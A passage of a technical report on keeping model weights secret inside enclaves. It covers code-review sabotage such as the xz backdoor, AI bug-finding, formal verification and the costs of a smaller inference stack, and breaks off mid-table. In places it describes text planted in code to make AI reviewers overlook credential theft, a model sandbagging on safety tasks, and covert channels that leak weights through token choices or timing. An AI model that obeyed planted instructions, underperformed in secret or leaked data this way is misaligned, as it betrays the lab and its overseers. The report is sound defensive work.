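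Reviewers who notice bad code may not be able to tell whether it is a mistake or deliberate. The recheck began because the university sent more poor patches in April 2021. Edge reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, took them for another deliberate test. Their author blamed an unreliable analysis tool, and the university later said that they had been submitted in good faith. An approver who finds a serious flaw in a colleague's code would face the same uncertainty when deciding whether to treat it as a mistake or start an investigation.

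The attack on xz, a compression library that many Linux systems use, was far more sophisticated. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan began sending harmless patches in October 2021. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, was an unpaid volunteer with too little time. Several people, probably invented by the attacker, wrote to complain about slow progress and demand a new maintainer. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add code directly, and The Intercept (2024) notes that nobody else had to approve it.

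In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor to xz that let an attacker run commands on certain Linux servers without logging in. It was well hidden, and nobody caught it by reviewing the code. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), explained in *xz backdoor* that part of it was in the release packages but never in the public repository, so someone who carefully read only the repository would have missed that part. Enclave approvers must check that the code they read is the code that goes into the image.

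Andres Freund discovered the xz backdoor by accident, after noticing that remote logins were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) gives the time for a failed login as about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund described himself as "not a security researcher". By the time he reported the backdoor, the malicious versions had been available for almost five weeks and had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora.

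Collin may also have missed one piece of sabotage that he handled himself. Jia Tan made a tiny change that disabled a security feature, and the project's history lists Collin as the committer. The timeline's author thought Collin had probably overlooked the error, though somebody could have forged the entry. Collin's later review notes on the Tukaani website mention no sign of forgery.

For those notes, Collin rechecked Jia Tan's work commit by commit. Most of it was fine, but Collin found some ordinary mistakes and a few malicious changes. The first complete version of the notes came out two months after the discovery. Collin knew the code best and still needed that long to recheck about 15 months of changes to one library, so a lab that discovered a traitor among its enclave developers could expect a very long recheck.

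### What a second approver adds

Two-person approval means that nobody's code enters the image until someone else has approved it. xz had lost this protection by 2023, and WhatsApp's system had a gap in it when its audit began. The rule can catch bad code and discourage people from submitting it.

How much extra approvers help catch flaws depends on how differently they think. Suppose each has a 46% chance of noticing a given flaw, as with the logged password. If their chances were independent, two approvers would catch it 71% of the time and five would catch it 95% of the time. But colleagues in a small team often have similar training and make the same assumptions about the system. If a flaw depends on a detail of GPU memory that none of them understands, five approvers are little more likely to catch it than one.

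People may also read less carefully when they expect someone else to check. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, one reviewer who had missed the use of MD5 said, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." A lab can reduce this effect by having approvers read separately and write down their findings before discussing them. It could also include someone from outside the team, whose blind spots are more likely to differ.

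Deterrence can work even when detection is poor. Let *q* be the chance that the second approver catches a planted flaw, *V* the value to the attacker if it gets through, and *C* the cost to the attacker of being caught. On average, an attempt pays off if

(1 − *q*) × *V* > *q* × *C*

If *q* is 20%, the loss from being caught has to be more than four times the gain from success to deter the attacker. An employee who has been offered a bribe may well stand to lose that much, because they could lose their career and go to prison. The attackers in the SL5 draft probably don't, since they might lose only one agent. The xz attacker lost an assumed name and the time spent building it up. Against such attackers, two-person approval has to work mostly through detection, for which the evidence is weaker than for deterrence.

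The hardest case is an attacker who is also an approver, because they know what the others check and can submit the code when they are busy, or ask the colleague who reads least carefully. The xz backdoor shows why counting approvals can mislead. Hans Jansen, probably an invented identity like Jia Tan, sent changes that the backdoor later relied on. Collin reworked the final one and Jia Tan merged it, so three names were involved but only Collin was acting honestly.

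A lab can at least verify that its approvers are real people, and it can choose the second approver at random. In a group of five, suppose that the author of a malicious change has one accomplice. A random draw from the other four would pick the accomplice a quarter of the time. If the lab required two approvals besides the author's, at least one would have to come from an honest colleague, who might still miss the flaw. (The lab would also have to record the draws, or the author could keep withdrawing the change until the right name came up.)

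Tired or hurried approvers weaken all of these arrangements. The xz attacker seems to have understood this, since the complaints to Collin made his lack of time look like a reason to hand over control. In March 2024, more accounts with no other online history pressed Debian to adopt the latest malicious version. An enclave team would face similar pressure for legitimate reasons. When someone publishes a fix for a serious flaw, the approvers have to decide quickly whether to install new code they have barely read or keep running code they know is unsafe. Switching off the affected feature, where possible, would give them more time.

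### What imperfect review costs an attacker

Supporters of review can argue that it is worthwhile even if it misses some flaws. The xz attacker spent more than two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, and the backdoor was then discovered within weeks. Without any review, the attacker could presumably have skipped most of that work. Requiring someone else to read every change also limits what a saboteur can attempt, because the code has to look useful and the saboteur has to answer questions about it convincingly.

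Review also leaves a record. Linux developers could find the 435 suspect commits because each carried a name or an address. A commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the board had thanked 85 developers for rechecking them. Collin could trace Jia Tan's changes the same way. A lab that logged who approved each enclave release could identify the images a disloyal employee had approved and stop releasing keys to those images. The record is a stronger deterrent at a lab than in open-source projects, because the lab knows who its employees are.

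This reply is convincing for attackers who are short of time or afraid of exposure, but less so for a state that plans over several years, and a record can't recover stolen weights. Secrecy also removes one advantage of open source. Freund was outside the xz project and happened to be testing a system that used it, whereas nobody outside the lab would run its private inference engine. The lab's own people would therefore need to investigate small slowdowns and odd errors, even when the service appears to work. The commenter on Edge's article who described the work of verifying a fix also thought that closed companies might be easier targets, since contractors can sometimes add code with little review.

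The lab could also measure how good its reviewers are. With the approvers' agreement in advance, which the Minnesota researchers never sought from Linux developers, it could slip harmless test flaws into the code they review and make sure none reached a real image. The group would have to catch 29 in a row for the lab to be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of such flaws. The test flaws would probably be easier to spot than those planted by a state's best programmers, so even a perfect score would leave some doubt. But if the group missed several, the lab would know it couldn't rely on reading to keep planted flaws out of its enclaves.

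## Can AI reviewers and machine-checked proofs replace reading?

The estimate of 81 person-years to read the functions in one vLLM run assumes that people do the reading. As of late 2026, AI models can search code for flaws far faster than people, and they can write machine-checked proofs that once took specialists years. Human reading speed is therefore no longer the main limit on finding accidental flaws. Deliberately planted flaws are harder to find, for AI reviewers as well as for people. To confirm that code does only what it should, people still have to read something, but it might be a specification rather than the code.

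### Flaws that AI has found in well-reviewed code

The August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, is a useful test because the organisers had added known flaws to the code. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, explains that the teams built autonomous systems to find and patch flaws in real C and Java projects. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70 added flaws, of which the systems found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%). (DARPA gives 86% and 68% elsewhere, which is consistent with dividing the same counts by 63, the number of challenges in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.) The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not added.

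Searching 54 million lines of code cost $359,000 in computing and model use, or about $6.65 per thousand lines. At that rate, searching the two million compiled lines of Ubuntu's kernel would cost about $14,000. One person would need 10,240 hours to read them.

Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company used its Claude Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 2026 the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating. One flaw, in the encryption library wolfSSL, which has a reputation for security, would have let an attacker forge certificates.

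OpenAI and Google have reported similar results. OpenAI's Codex Security tool scanned 1.2 million commits in 30 days and flagged 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits*. The affected projects included OpenSSH and Chromium. The tool produced less than half as many false positives as an early prototype, but this is hard to interpret without the prototype's rate. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes a Google tool that found over 100 verified high-severity flaws in two days.

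These results weaken the argument that public scrutiny has already made widely used code safe. But they also strengthen the case for the standard stack, because a lab can now afford to search every open-source layer of it for bugs.

An approver can't tell from the 2026 counts how many flaws the models missed, because nobody knows the true number of flaws in those projects. The 90.6% figure measures false alarms. DARPA's contest has a known total, but it tested bug-finding rather than resistance to sabotage. A saboteur can run candidate flaws past the available AI reviewers and submit one that they all miss.

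People also have to check, report and fix the flaws that models find. Anthropic calls their capacity to do this the new bottleneck, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for only 629 (Anthropic, 2026). Suppose an enclave image draws on 100 open-source projects, each with the average number of findings from the May scan, and a person needs half a day to check each finding. Checking all 2,300 findings would take about five person-years, and checking only the 620 serious ones would take about 1.4. The lab could reduce this work by having models reproduce the flaws first, or by deleting a component instead of repairing it.

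### Attackers with the same tools

Anthropic expected models with similar abilities to become widely available soon after its May report. An attacker with the $1 billion budget in the SL5 draft could easily afford a $14,000 scan and could repeat it with many models. The attacker may also have the source code. Google's tool found its 100 flaws during an investigation into stolen company repositories, and the thieves could have searched the same files.

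The lab has an advantage because it can search an image before release, with full knowledge of the configuration, and fix what it finds. How much this helps depends on how many flaws the image has at the start. The table uses the earlier illustration's assumptions of 0.5 defects per thousand lines, with one defect in 100 able to expose the weights. It adds an AI search that has a given probability of finding each such flaw and leading to a fix.

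| Kernel | Chance of a usable flaw with no AI search | After a search that finds 90% | After a search that finds 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu's Linux kernel | Over 99.9% | 64% | 10% |
| Gramine-TDX | 25% | 3% | 0.3% |

On these assumptions, the large kernel is still more likely to contain a usable flaw after a 90% search than the small one is with no search. So there is still a case for a smaller stack, even with good AI review. The figures also assume, optimistically, that the search misses flaws independently.

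### When the reviewer has to be trusted

If a lab releases code because an AI model found nothing wrong with it, the secrecy of the weights depends on that model. An attacker may try to manipulate the model through the code. A story linked from EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that six proposed changes to two cryptocurrency wallets included code to steal credentials and text urging AI reviewers to overlook the uploads. Nobody merged the changes. A careful human would find such text suspicious, so a lab shouldn't let an AI reviewer's approval entirely replace a human's.

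The model could also deliberately do poor work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety tasks without disclosing it. This is a particular concern for enclave review, because a lab would probably use its own best model to review the code that guards that model's weights.

Using models from several developers reduces dependence on any one of them. A lab can run other developers' open-weight models on its own machines without sending those developers its source code. It can also plant harmless flaws in the code to test the models, as it would to test human reviewers. But a clean report is weak evidence if the reviewer could have missed or concealed something, and no number of clean reports proves that the code has no flaws.

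### What seL4's proof covers

Formal verification avoids much of this problem because an approver doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. It works in four steps.

1. People write a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must and must not do.
2. They write a model of how the programming language or processor behaves.
3. A person or an AI writes a proof that every possible run of the program, under that model, meets the specification.
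4. A proof checker, which is a much smaller program, verifies each step of the proof and rejects it if any step fails.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models because the proof checker rejects anything they hallucinate. Approvers don't need to read the proof, however long it is, but they do have to trust the checker, the model of the machine and the specification.

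The microkernel seL4 is the best-known example. Proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). (The figure of 12 person-years given earlier probably leaves out general tools the team built along the way.) The central result is functional correctness, meaning that the kernel behaves only as its specification allows. seL4's developers also extended the proofs to the compiled binary, so that users don't have to trust the compiler, and proved explicit security theorems. According to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, the confidentiality theorem shows that on 64-bit Arm processors the kernel stops an application from learning information without authorisation.

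The proofs assume that the hardware works as the model describes and that devices cannot read or write arbitrary memory. They do not cover leaks through timing. The assumption about devices matters on a machine with a GPU, because the GPU can access main memory directly at addresses the driver gives it. A verified kernel under an unverified GPU driver therefore needs separate, correctly configured hardware to restrict the GPU's access.

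### The proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs took so much work that they were confined to small programs like seL4. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and Theorem started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source libraries by running them on large numbers of generated inputs. Each library already had small test programs for this purpose.

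EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the team turned the expected outcome of these tests into a formal statement that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The proofs cover every input under the size limit, not just those a fuzz test tries.

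The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls into a library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a binary of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

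The guarantee has precise limits.

- It applies to the tested entry points, and other functions in the same library may still have bugs.
- The programs ran on a model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. GPU servers mostly use x86 processors, and some use Arm.
- Each program had a single thread and included all its libraries in one file. Inference servers use many threads and load libraries as they start.
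- Some proofs apply only to the patched version of a library.

Despite these limits, such proofs suit some of the most exposed code in an enclave. A proof like Claude's, done for the right processor and the decoder's actual settings, would have revealed the memory corruption behind vLLM's video flaw before release.

Other teams are extending the method to the software that inference servers use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the whole run of an x86 program under Linux, again with all its libraries in one file. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes AI agents that translated functions of the standard Python interpreter into the proof language Lean, tested the translations against real Python and proved properties of them. By November, the agents had covered 16% of the interpreter. The work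 produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt memory.

Asking a model to write a proof about code may also be a better way to review the code than asking it to look for bugs. Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports that frontier models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when they had to write proofs about the same C++ code. To write a proof, the model must account for every case, and it gets stuck where the code is wrong.

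### A specification for secret weights

None of the 123-library proofs would stop a program from leaking the weights. RAND gives the example of code that returns one weight when given its position. A programmer could write it in safe Rust and check that every position lies within the file. The code would then never crash or access the wrong memory, whatever the request, so it would satisfy the property that Claude proved, but an attacker could still use it to copy the whole model by requesting every position.

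A weight-serving runtime needs a different specification: no output may depend on the weights except through the model's computed answer. To state this exactly, let

- *W* be the weights;
- *x* be everything that users and the host send to the enclave;
- *s* be the random numbers used to choose tokens;
- *f*(*W*, *x*, *s*) be the answers that the model should give;
- Out(*W*, *x*, *s*) be everything that leaves the enclave, including logs and error messages.

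Then for any two sets of weights *W* and *W′* of the same shape, and for all *x* and *s*:

if *f*(*W*, *x*, *s*) = *f*(*W′*, *x*, *s*), then Out(*W*, *x*, *s*) = Out(*W′*, *x*, *s*)

If two sets of weights would give the same answers, an outsider must not be able to tell which set the enclave holds. Code that returns a single weight fails this test. Change that weight by an amount too small to alter any answer, and the number that the program returns still changes. (The proof also has to assume that encryption works, because the host sees the encrypted weights.)

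The random numbers are in the definition because a saboteur could abuse them. A language model usually has several plausible next tokens, and the server picks one at random. A sabotaged server could use bits of the weights to make the choice instead, and the text would still read normally. At one bit per token, a public service producing 1.5 million tokens per second would send out a 1 TB model in about 62 days. Fixing *s* in advance, from a source that the server can't influence, makes this a violation. Rinberg and colleagues' checking server relies on the same idea, but it tests answers after they are generated. A proof would rule out the behaviour beforehand.

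| Leak | Ruled out by memory safety? | Ruled out by the secrecy specification? |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile video makes a decoder corrupt memory | Yes | Yes |
| A Python server unpacks a message that contains an attacker's code | No | Yes |
| A debugging command returns a weight | No | Yes |
| Token choices encode bits of the weights | No | Yes, if *s* is fixed |
| Response times encode bits of the weights | No | Only if Out includes timing |
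| A user trains an imitation on the model's answers | No | No |

### Proofs of secrecy in deployed software

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has proved a property of this form for part of its hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes that part, a small Rust component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor registers and devices. Saidi explains that the confidentiality proof shows outsiders can distinguish two states of a virtual machine only through information the machine is permitted to release. A confidentiality proof for model weights could have the same structure, with the model's answers as the permitted information.

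AWS's proof so far covers the calls that create, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. The verified code protects a virtual machine from others on the same host and from AWS staff, but it doesn't protect the weights from an inference server running inside the same virtual machine. A lab would still have to deal with flaws in vLLM or the GPU driver.

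Google's work on Signal, the encrypted messaging system, is closer to what a lab needs because it concerns secrets that an application handles. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents proved secrecy and authentication properties for compiled code from Signal's main library, writing about 6.5 million lines of proof in four weeks. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which make up the specifications and a model of the Arm processor. At the reading speed used for the group of five approvers, with two people reading each line, reading those lines would take about three weeks. Specifications may take longer to read per line than code, but the processor model can be reused.

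As a test, the team put two old bugs back into the program, and the agents proved that each one broke a security theorem. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the proofs leave out group chats, key generation and side channels. An enclave would need proofs about key generation in particular, because a saboteur who makes the weights' encryption key predictable doesn't need to attack the server to decrypt them.

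### GPU kernels and closed libraries

The secrecy specification would be much harder to prove for a whole inference stack, because every GPU kernel that accesses the weights has to compute the intended operation and nothing else. Existing tools usually check something narrower. GPUVerify, from Imperial College London, can prove that the threads of a GPU kernel don't interfere with one another, but like Honeycomb's validator, it could pass a kernel that copies weights into its output.

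A proof of the full calculation must also account for rounding. GPUs add up long lists of numbers in parallel, and a different order gives a slightly different total. If the specification requires one exact result, engineers must fix the order of every addition, which can slow the kernel down. If it allows a small error, a saboteur can hide data in the permitted differences. Much of that data would disappear when the server turns the results into tokens, but not when two tokens are almost equally likely.

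Proofs about GPU code are also harder because NVIDIA documents PTX, an intermediate language for GPU programs, but publishes much less about the machine code that its chips execute. A proof about a kernel's PTX applies to the machine code only if NVIDIA's closed compiler translates it correctly. Proving something about the machine code directly would require outsiders to reconstruct a model of the GPU.

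Closed source is no longer a complete barrier to proofs about CPU code, since Leip's and Anthropic's proofs work on compiled programs. Size and complexity are still serious barriers. After Negativa-ML removed the code that the vLLM run didn't use, 230 MB of CPU code remained. At a rough average of four bytes per instruction, that is about 58 million instructions, or 3,200 times as many as in the 18,000-instruction binary. If proofs grew in proportion, they would total about 1.9 billion lines. That is only about ten times what Claude wrote for the 123 libraries, so length alone may not rule out such proofs for long. But the libraries are separate programs with modest interfaces, whereas PyTorch and CUDA share memory across many threads and exchange commands with a GPU whose firmware nobody outside NVIDIA can inspect.

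A lab can start with the smaller parts that it writes itself, such as the attestation checks, the encryption proxy and the limiter on outbound data. AI has already verified comparable code, and WhatsApp's auditors found their high-severity flaws in the same kinds of parts.

### Errors that a correct proof leaves in place

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the main difficulty has become writing the right specification and model. Phones running WhatsApp accepted old attestations, and a proof that they checked every signature correctly would not have caught this unless the specification also required attestations to be recent. An AI model that helps write the specification could omit such a requirement by mistake or on purpose, and the proof checker would not detect the omission. The approvers therefore have to read the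 specification as carefully as they would have read the code, and try to think of leaks that it permits.

Timing is the most likely omission. A sabotaged server could send one bit per token by choosing between two delays, which is as fast as the scheme that manipulates token choices, although network noise would reduce the rate. Adding timing to Out would require modeling how long every CPU and GPU operation takes, which is probably unrealistic for a commercial chip. It would be simpler to have the limiter outside the enclave release answers on a fixed schedule, which would hide the enclave's delays from users but make them wait slightly longer.

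Hardware can also behave differently from the model that the proofs assume. A processor bug that exposes one program's memory to another would undermine every proof about the software running on it, and so would an attacker with physical access who reads data from the chip. Proofs can greatly reduce how much software a small group has to read, but the group still needs to trust the chip and its vendor.

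## What shrinking the stack costs

Confidential mode slows inference whether the software in the enclave is large or small. Replacing that software with a smaller stack removes features, may also reduce speed, and requires paying people to maintain the replacement. Benchmarks of "confidential inference" nearly always measure only the slowdown from confidential mode, so they don't show the effects of switching to a smaller stack.

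### The overhead of confidential mode

Calculation inside the GPU runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured matrix multiplication on a B300, a Blackwell chip, at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delays come from traffic between the CPU and the GPU, which software has to encrypt and copy through shared memory, and from traffic between GPUs.

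*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* traces much of the performance loss to kernel launches. On a B200, each launch took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. vLLM made about 185 launches for each step of a 9-billion-parameter model. This added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, and throughput fell by a third. Larger batches reduce the relative slowdown because each step does more work with the same number of launches. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog found a similar pattern on an H100, where most GPU kernels ran at their normal speed but took longer to launch and queue.

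Another delay occurs when the CPU collects each new token. Normally the inference server prepares the next step while the GPU is still sending the token back. In confidential mode the server must wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by moving the copy to a separate thread.

The measured performance losses vary widely with the load and the software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) report figures for Hopper chips. All the Blackwell figures come from companies that sell confidential computing. NVIDIA published its own in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, Yin and Wang work at Phala, and the B200 study comes from Confidential.ai. Verma and Drean, who wrote *How does NVIDIA Confidential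 Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026), write for Tinfoil, a vendor that runs models in enclaves.

| GPUs | Model, load and software | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama 2 7B, various batch sizes and inputs | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
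| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 requests at a time, standard SGLang | 34–39% | Confidential.ai |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 1–32 requests at a time, patched SGLang | Under 1% | Confidential.ai |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at a time, patched SGLang | About 3%, or 14% with short answers | Confidential.ai |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4–256 requests at a time, patched SGLang | 1–7.5% | NVIDIA |
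| B300 | Two models of about 27 billion parameters, vLLM | 13% and 28% | Yin and Wang (vendor) |
| Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, 1–32 requests at a time, standard vLLM | 30–48% | Verma and Drean (vendor) |

(Wang and colleagues report larger gaps, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the confidential figure. The table divides by normal throughput.)

Tinfoil suggests planning for a loss of about 14% on busy Hopper machines and 25–30% on busy Blackwell ones. Its engineers reduced the loss to about 1% with an inference engine that NVIDIA had tuned for confidential mode, so the planning figures mostly reflect untuned software. Overhead was highest with speculative decoding, in which the server predicts several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. This roughly tripled the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU, to as much as 70%.

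Part of Blackwell's overhead comes from taking the switches between GPUs out of the TCB. Hopper's switches can add up partial results as they pass through, but Blackwell's receive only encrypted traffic, so the GPUs have to do the adding.

Removing Ubuntu's services or half of the guest kernel wouldn't change these losses, but redesigning the inference engine could reduce them. Cheng and colleagues counted 293 kernel launches per token for Qwen3-8B when every operation has its own GPU kernel. If each launch takes 12 microseconds in confidential mode, a megakernel that needed only one launch would save about 3.5 milliseconds per token. Cheng and colleagues didn't test that mode, and ordinary engines can save much of the same time with CUDA graphs, which record a series of launches and replay them with one command.

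Small changes can also help a lot. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of vLLM's loss on one workload by changing a single setting, and up to 92% with a 30-line patch, though they lost access to the B300 before they could repeat the second result. A lab that replaces SGLang with its own engine has to build equivalents of the patches NVIDIA contributes to SGLang.

### What a general inference server provides

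*Flama* (2026) names batching, memory management and multi-GPU support as vLLM's main contributions. A small runtime has to rebuild or omit each of these, along with other features that matter.

| Feature | What it does | Cost of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous batching | Lets new requests join a batch as others finish | GPUs wait for the longest answer in each batch |
| Paged key-value cache | Stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens in small blocks of memory | Fewer conversations fit on a GPU |
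| Prefix caching | Reuses those results when requests begin with the same text | The server repeats work, especially for agents that resend their history |
| Multi-GPU and multi-machine parallelism | Splits a model across several chips | The largest models won't run |
| Quantised formats | Store weights in fewer bits | The lab needs more memory, and so more GPUs |
| Quick support for new models | Reuses code that others have written for each new design | Engineers must write the support and approvers must read it |

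A lab serving a model with hundreds of billions of parameters has to keep parallelism, and it needs batching and paging at any serious load. But it can give up a lot of generality. Engines typically support dozens of model series, according to *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), while the lab may need only one.

It is hard to keep an engine small as users ask for more. LMSYS (2024) wrote that the core schedulers of its inference server, SGLang, took fewer than 4,000 lines of code. By December 2025 the whole codebase had nearly 300,000 lines of Python. The first count covers only the schedulers, but SGLang clearly grew a great deal as its developers added features.

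### How fast small engines run

SGLang's own developers ran the closest like-for-like test. LMSYS's *Mini-SGLang* (2025) describes an engine with about 5,000 lines of Python that keeps continuous batching, tensor parallelism and most of SGLang's important optimisations. It has about a sixtieth of SGLang's Python code, though it supports only a few models. The developers ran both engines on four H200 GPUs with Qwen3-32B, replaying 1,000 requests from a real service, and found "nearly identical performance". Both engines ran without prefix caching, which probably makes the test less representative of services for AI agents.

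*Understanding LLM Inference Through Nano-vLLM* (2026) describes an even smaller engine, which has about 1,200 lines and runs about as fast as vLLM. Mini-SGLang outperformed it in LMSYS's tests, and LMSYS credits overlap scheduling, which prepares the next batch on the CPU while the GPU is busy. Confidential mode disrupts this kind of overlap, so Mini-SGLang might lose that advantage in an enclave unless somebody added the fix for copying tokens.

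These line counts greatly overstate the reduction in trusted code. Both engines still run on Python and PyTorch and call specialised libraries such as FlashAttention for the hardest GPU work. A group of approvers could read Mini-SGLang in under a week, but switching to it would replace only the top layer of the stack.

Single-kernel designs change more of the stack, and several have beaten general servers.

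- Cheng and colleagues measured their compiler's largest lead over vLLM and SGLang with one request at a time. It was 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast when they spread a small model over up to eight H100s. They tested batches of at most 16, while a busy service may run hundreds of requests together. The compiler has about 96,000 lines, which would take the approvers 11 weeks to read.
- Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025), in *We Bought the Whole GPU*, wrote a megakernel for Llama-70B on H100s. It finished 65,536 prompts with over 22% higher throughput than SGLang. They warn that it is research code and sensitive to compiler versions.
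- Cohere (2026), an AI company, built a full serving system around a megakernel, with continuous batching and a paged cache. It reports that vLLM reached only 39% of the speed that the H100's memory would allow for its model, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

Specialisation can also improve speed without a megakernel. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Tokasaurus*, a research engine for large batches, had more than three times the throughput of vLLM and SGLang on eight L40S GPUs, using a method of splitting the model that needs little communication between GPUs. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) found that vLLM and TensorRT-LLM were both slower than plain Hugging Face Transformers, a general library, at compressing text with a small model. According to the paper, this is because compression has to process tokens in strict order, while the two servers are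 built for a different job.

Full-size engines also differ in speed, so an engine's size alone doesn't determine how fast it is. In *Bench360* (2025), SGLang produced about twice as many tokens per second as TGI, another general server, on an L4 GPU with batches of 32.

There is less evidence about dropping PyTorch on a busy server. llama.cpp doesn't use PyTorch, but *vLLM or llama.cpp* (Umesh, 2025) found that vLLM's throughput scales well as more users connect, while llama.cpp is better suited to serving one request efficiently. Reaching the speeds of the best megakernels also takes rare skills. *ThunderKittens 2.0* (Hazy Research, 2026) reports that a few unnecessarily strict instructions for ordering memory accesses had reduced its megakernel's performance by over 10%. Removing too many such instructions would have caused errors. A private engine will probably be slower, at least at first,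 if the lab has nobody who can judge which of these instructions are needed.

### Maintaining a private engine

A lab that writes its own engine also takes on work that a large community does for vLLM. It has to follow every security fix in vLLM, SGLang and their dependencies, and work out whether its own engine has the same flaw. In 2025, for example, copied message-handling code spread a flaw through several inference servers, and a private engine could easily have inherited it.

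Engineers have to adapt their GPU code to each new generation of chips, and the approvers have to review it again. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Rubin architecture as the third generation of its confidential computing, after Hopper and Blackwell. Software can break even between chips of the same generation. Yin and Wang needed a newer build of vLLM for the B300 because the one they used on another Blackwell card wouldn't run on it. Cheng and colleagues say they can move their compiler to a new chip by updating only the part that generates code for individual tasks. Hand-written megakernels, by contrast, take deep expertise and don't carry over between models or GPUs.

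Debugging is harder inside an enclave. NVIDIA's profiler turns off its GPU tracing in confidential mode, and the usual GPU timers become unreliable, because precise timings could leak secrets. Yang and colleagues had to use a special development mode to read performance counters. A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory, so a dump from the inference server could contain the weights, and the enclave shouldn't write it anywhere an outsider could read. Engineers have to reproduce failures on a separate machine with dummy weights, though some bugs may appear only under real traffic. The same restrictions apply to vLLM in an enclave, but when vLLM crashes, someone else has often had the same crash outside an enclave and reported the cause.

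The lab also needs enough people who understand the engine. If two engineers wrote most of the GPU kernels and one leaves, the approvers may have nobody independent to ask about changes the other makes.

A private fork can become less examined than the software it came from. Suppose a lab copies vLLM, deletes the features it doesn't need and rewrites the scheduler. At first, many other companies still run most of the remaining code. As the lab changes more of it, outside bug reports increasingly describe code that the fork no longer has, and upstream fixes stop applying cleanly, so someone has to adapt each one by hand. A busy team will postpone the fixes that look irrelevant. Attackers who have stolen the fork can read the same bug reports and check which fixes are missing.

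After a few years, perhaps ten people have read the current version, including the five or so who wrote it. The lab can still run AI reviewers over its private code as cheaply as over public code, which makes up for much of the lost scrutiny. It is harder to replace outsiders who find flaws by accident, as Andres Freund did with the xz backdoor.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose a lab serves its models on 10,000 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour, or about $263 million a year. It hires 25 more people than the standard stack would need, to write, maintain and review a smaller one. At $600,000 each, including overheads, they cost $15 million a year. These figures are illustrative assumptions.

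If the smaller stack loses a fraction *L* of throughput, the lab needs 1/(1 − *L*) times as many GPUs to serve the same traffic. With a yearly fleet cost of *F*, the loss costs

*F* × *L* / (1 − *L*)

The table shows this cost for three fleet sizes. The last row gives the loss at which the extra GPUs cost as much as the team. If the team costs *T*, that loss is *T* / (*F* + *T*).

| Throughput lost | 1,000 GPUs | 10,000 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
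|---|---|---|---|
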